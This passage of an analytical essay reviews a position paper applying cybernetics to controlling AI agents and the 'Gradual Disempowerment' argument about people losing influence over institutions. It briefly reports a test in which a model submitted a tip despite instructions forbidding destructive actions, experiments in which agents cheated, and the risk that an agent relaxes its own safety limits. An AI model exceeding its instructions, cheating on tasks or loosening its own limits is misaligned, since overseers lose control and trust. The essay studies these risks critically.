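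This responds well to Wiener's concern about irrevocable action, but it depends on classifying actions correctly. The instructions in the Philadelphia test already prohibited destructive submissions, and the model still sent the tip. A safer version would treat every form as destructive unless a person had put it on an approved list. But if agents submitted 10,000 forms a day and each took 30 seconds to check, people would spend about 83 hours a day on approvals. Wang and colleagues recognise that human approval may become a bottleneck and leave open which actions should require it.

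Some of the principles differ from the theories they come from. Wang and colleagues write that complete control requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment. Ashby's law requires this only when every disturbance needs a different response. The reviewer who blocks harmful actions can use the same response for many different actions.

They also use ultrastability differently from Ashby. In his homeostat, the second loop changes the machine's connections, while the limits the machine must stay within are fixed. In their design, an outer loop can revise the goal region if the agent persistently fails to stay inside it. If a safety limit is too strict for the agent to meet, the agent might then relax it. They include asking a person before revising a goal as an option, but this should be required for safety limits.

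Wang and colleagues report no experiments of their own in their position paper. They say the benefits of existing "harnesses", the software that controls how a model uses tools, show that closing the feedback loop is important. But a harness may also change the model's instructions, tools and memory, so we can't tell from better results which change helped. Vaid's experiments support one part of the proposal more directly, because changing what agents read about earlier attempts changed how often they cheated.

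The paper answers three objections: that larger models will make such principles unnecessary, that cybernetics is too abstract to be useful, and that the ideas are not new. Its best answer to the second is that its recommendations are specific enough to test. Developers could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the diagnosis rule and compare the results. Until they do, the cybernetic argument gives them a reason to try the rule but no estimate of its benefit. The same is true of the paper's claim that monitoring an agent for repetition is the most valuable improvement available and the one that takes the fewest resources.

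### Institutions that stop depending on people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might lose influence over the institutions that instruct AI agents, even if every agent obeyed its instructions. As AI takes over more of the work, economies, cultures and states could each drift away from what people want. This could happen without any AI seizing power, and each step could seem sensible to those who took it.

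Institutions respond to people partly because they need them. A company that treats its staff badly may face a strike, and a government that loses public support may find it harder to collect taxes or recruit soldiers. These consequences are negative feedback. If AI replaces the workers and soldiers, and taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, this feedback weakens.

In a proportional loop with gain K, a disturbance d produces a deviation x = d/(1 + K). Suppose that, without resistance, some pressure would move a government's policy 10 units away from what its citizens want. If their resistance has a gain of 4, the policy moves 2 units. If the gain falls to 0.25, it moves 8. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured such a gain for a government, and public resistance may have little effect until it reaches a threshold.

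Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's. Measurement would matter because a slow change may not cause alarm at any one moment. It would have to cover more than prosperity, since people could live well for some time while losing the ability to object.

One reply is that people don't need to be useful to have power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies take care not to offend them because they vote. People could also own shares in AI companies and use AI advisers to protect their interests. If the advisers were loyal and competent, citizens might understand their governments' actions better than they do now.

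The example of pensioners is not a complete answer, however, because pensioners live among working people who share many of their interests and expect to grow old themselves. Their votes and property also depend on officials, judges and police officers who uphold the law. If machines did those jobs, a right to vote would protect people only as long as the machines and whoever directed them complied with election results.

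Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Some have been barely accountable to their citizens. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government stops depending on workers' taxes, if they are already strong. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, courts and army, so its experience can't show what would happen in a state that didn't.
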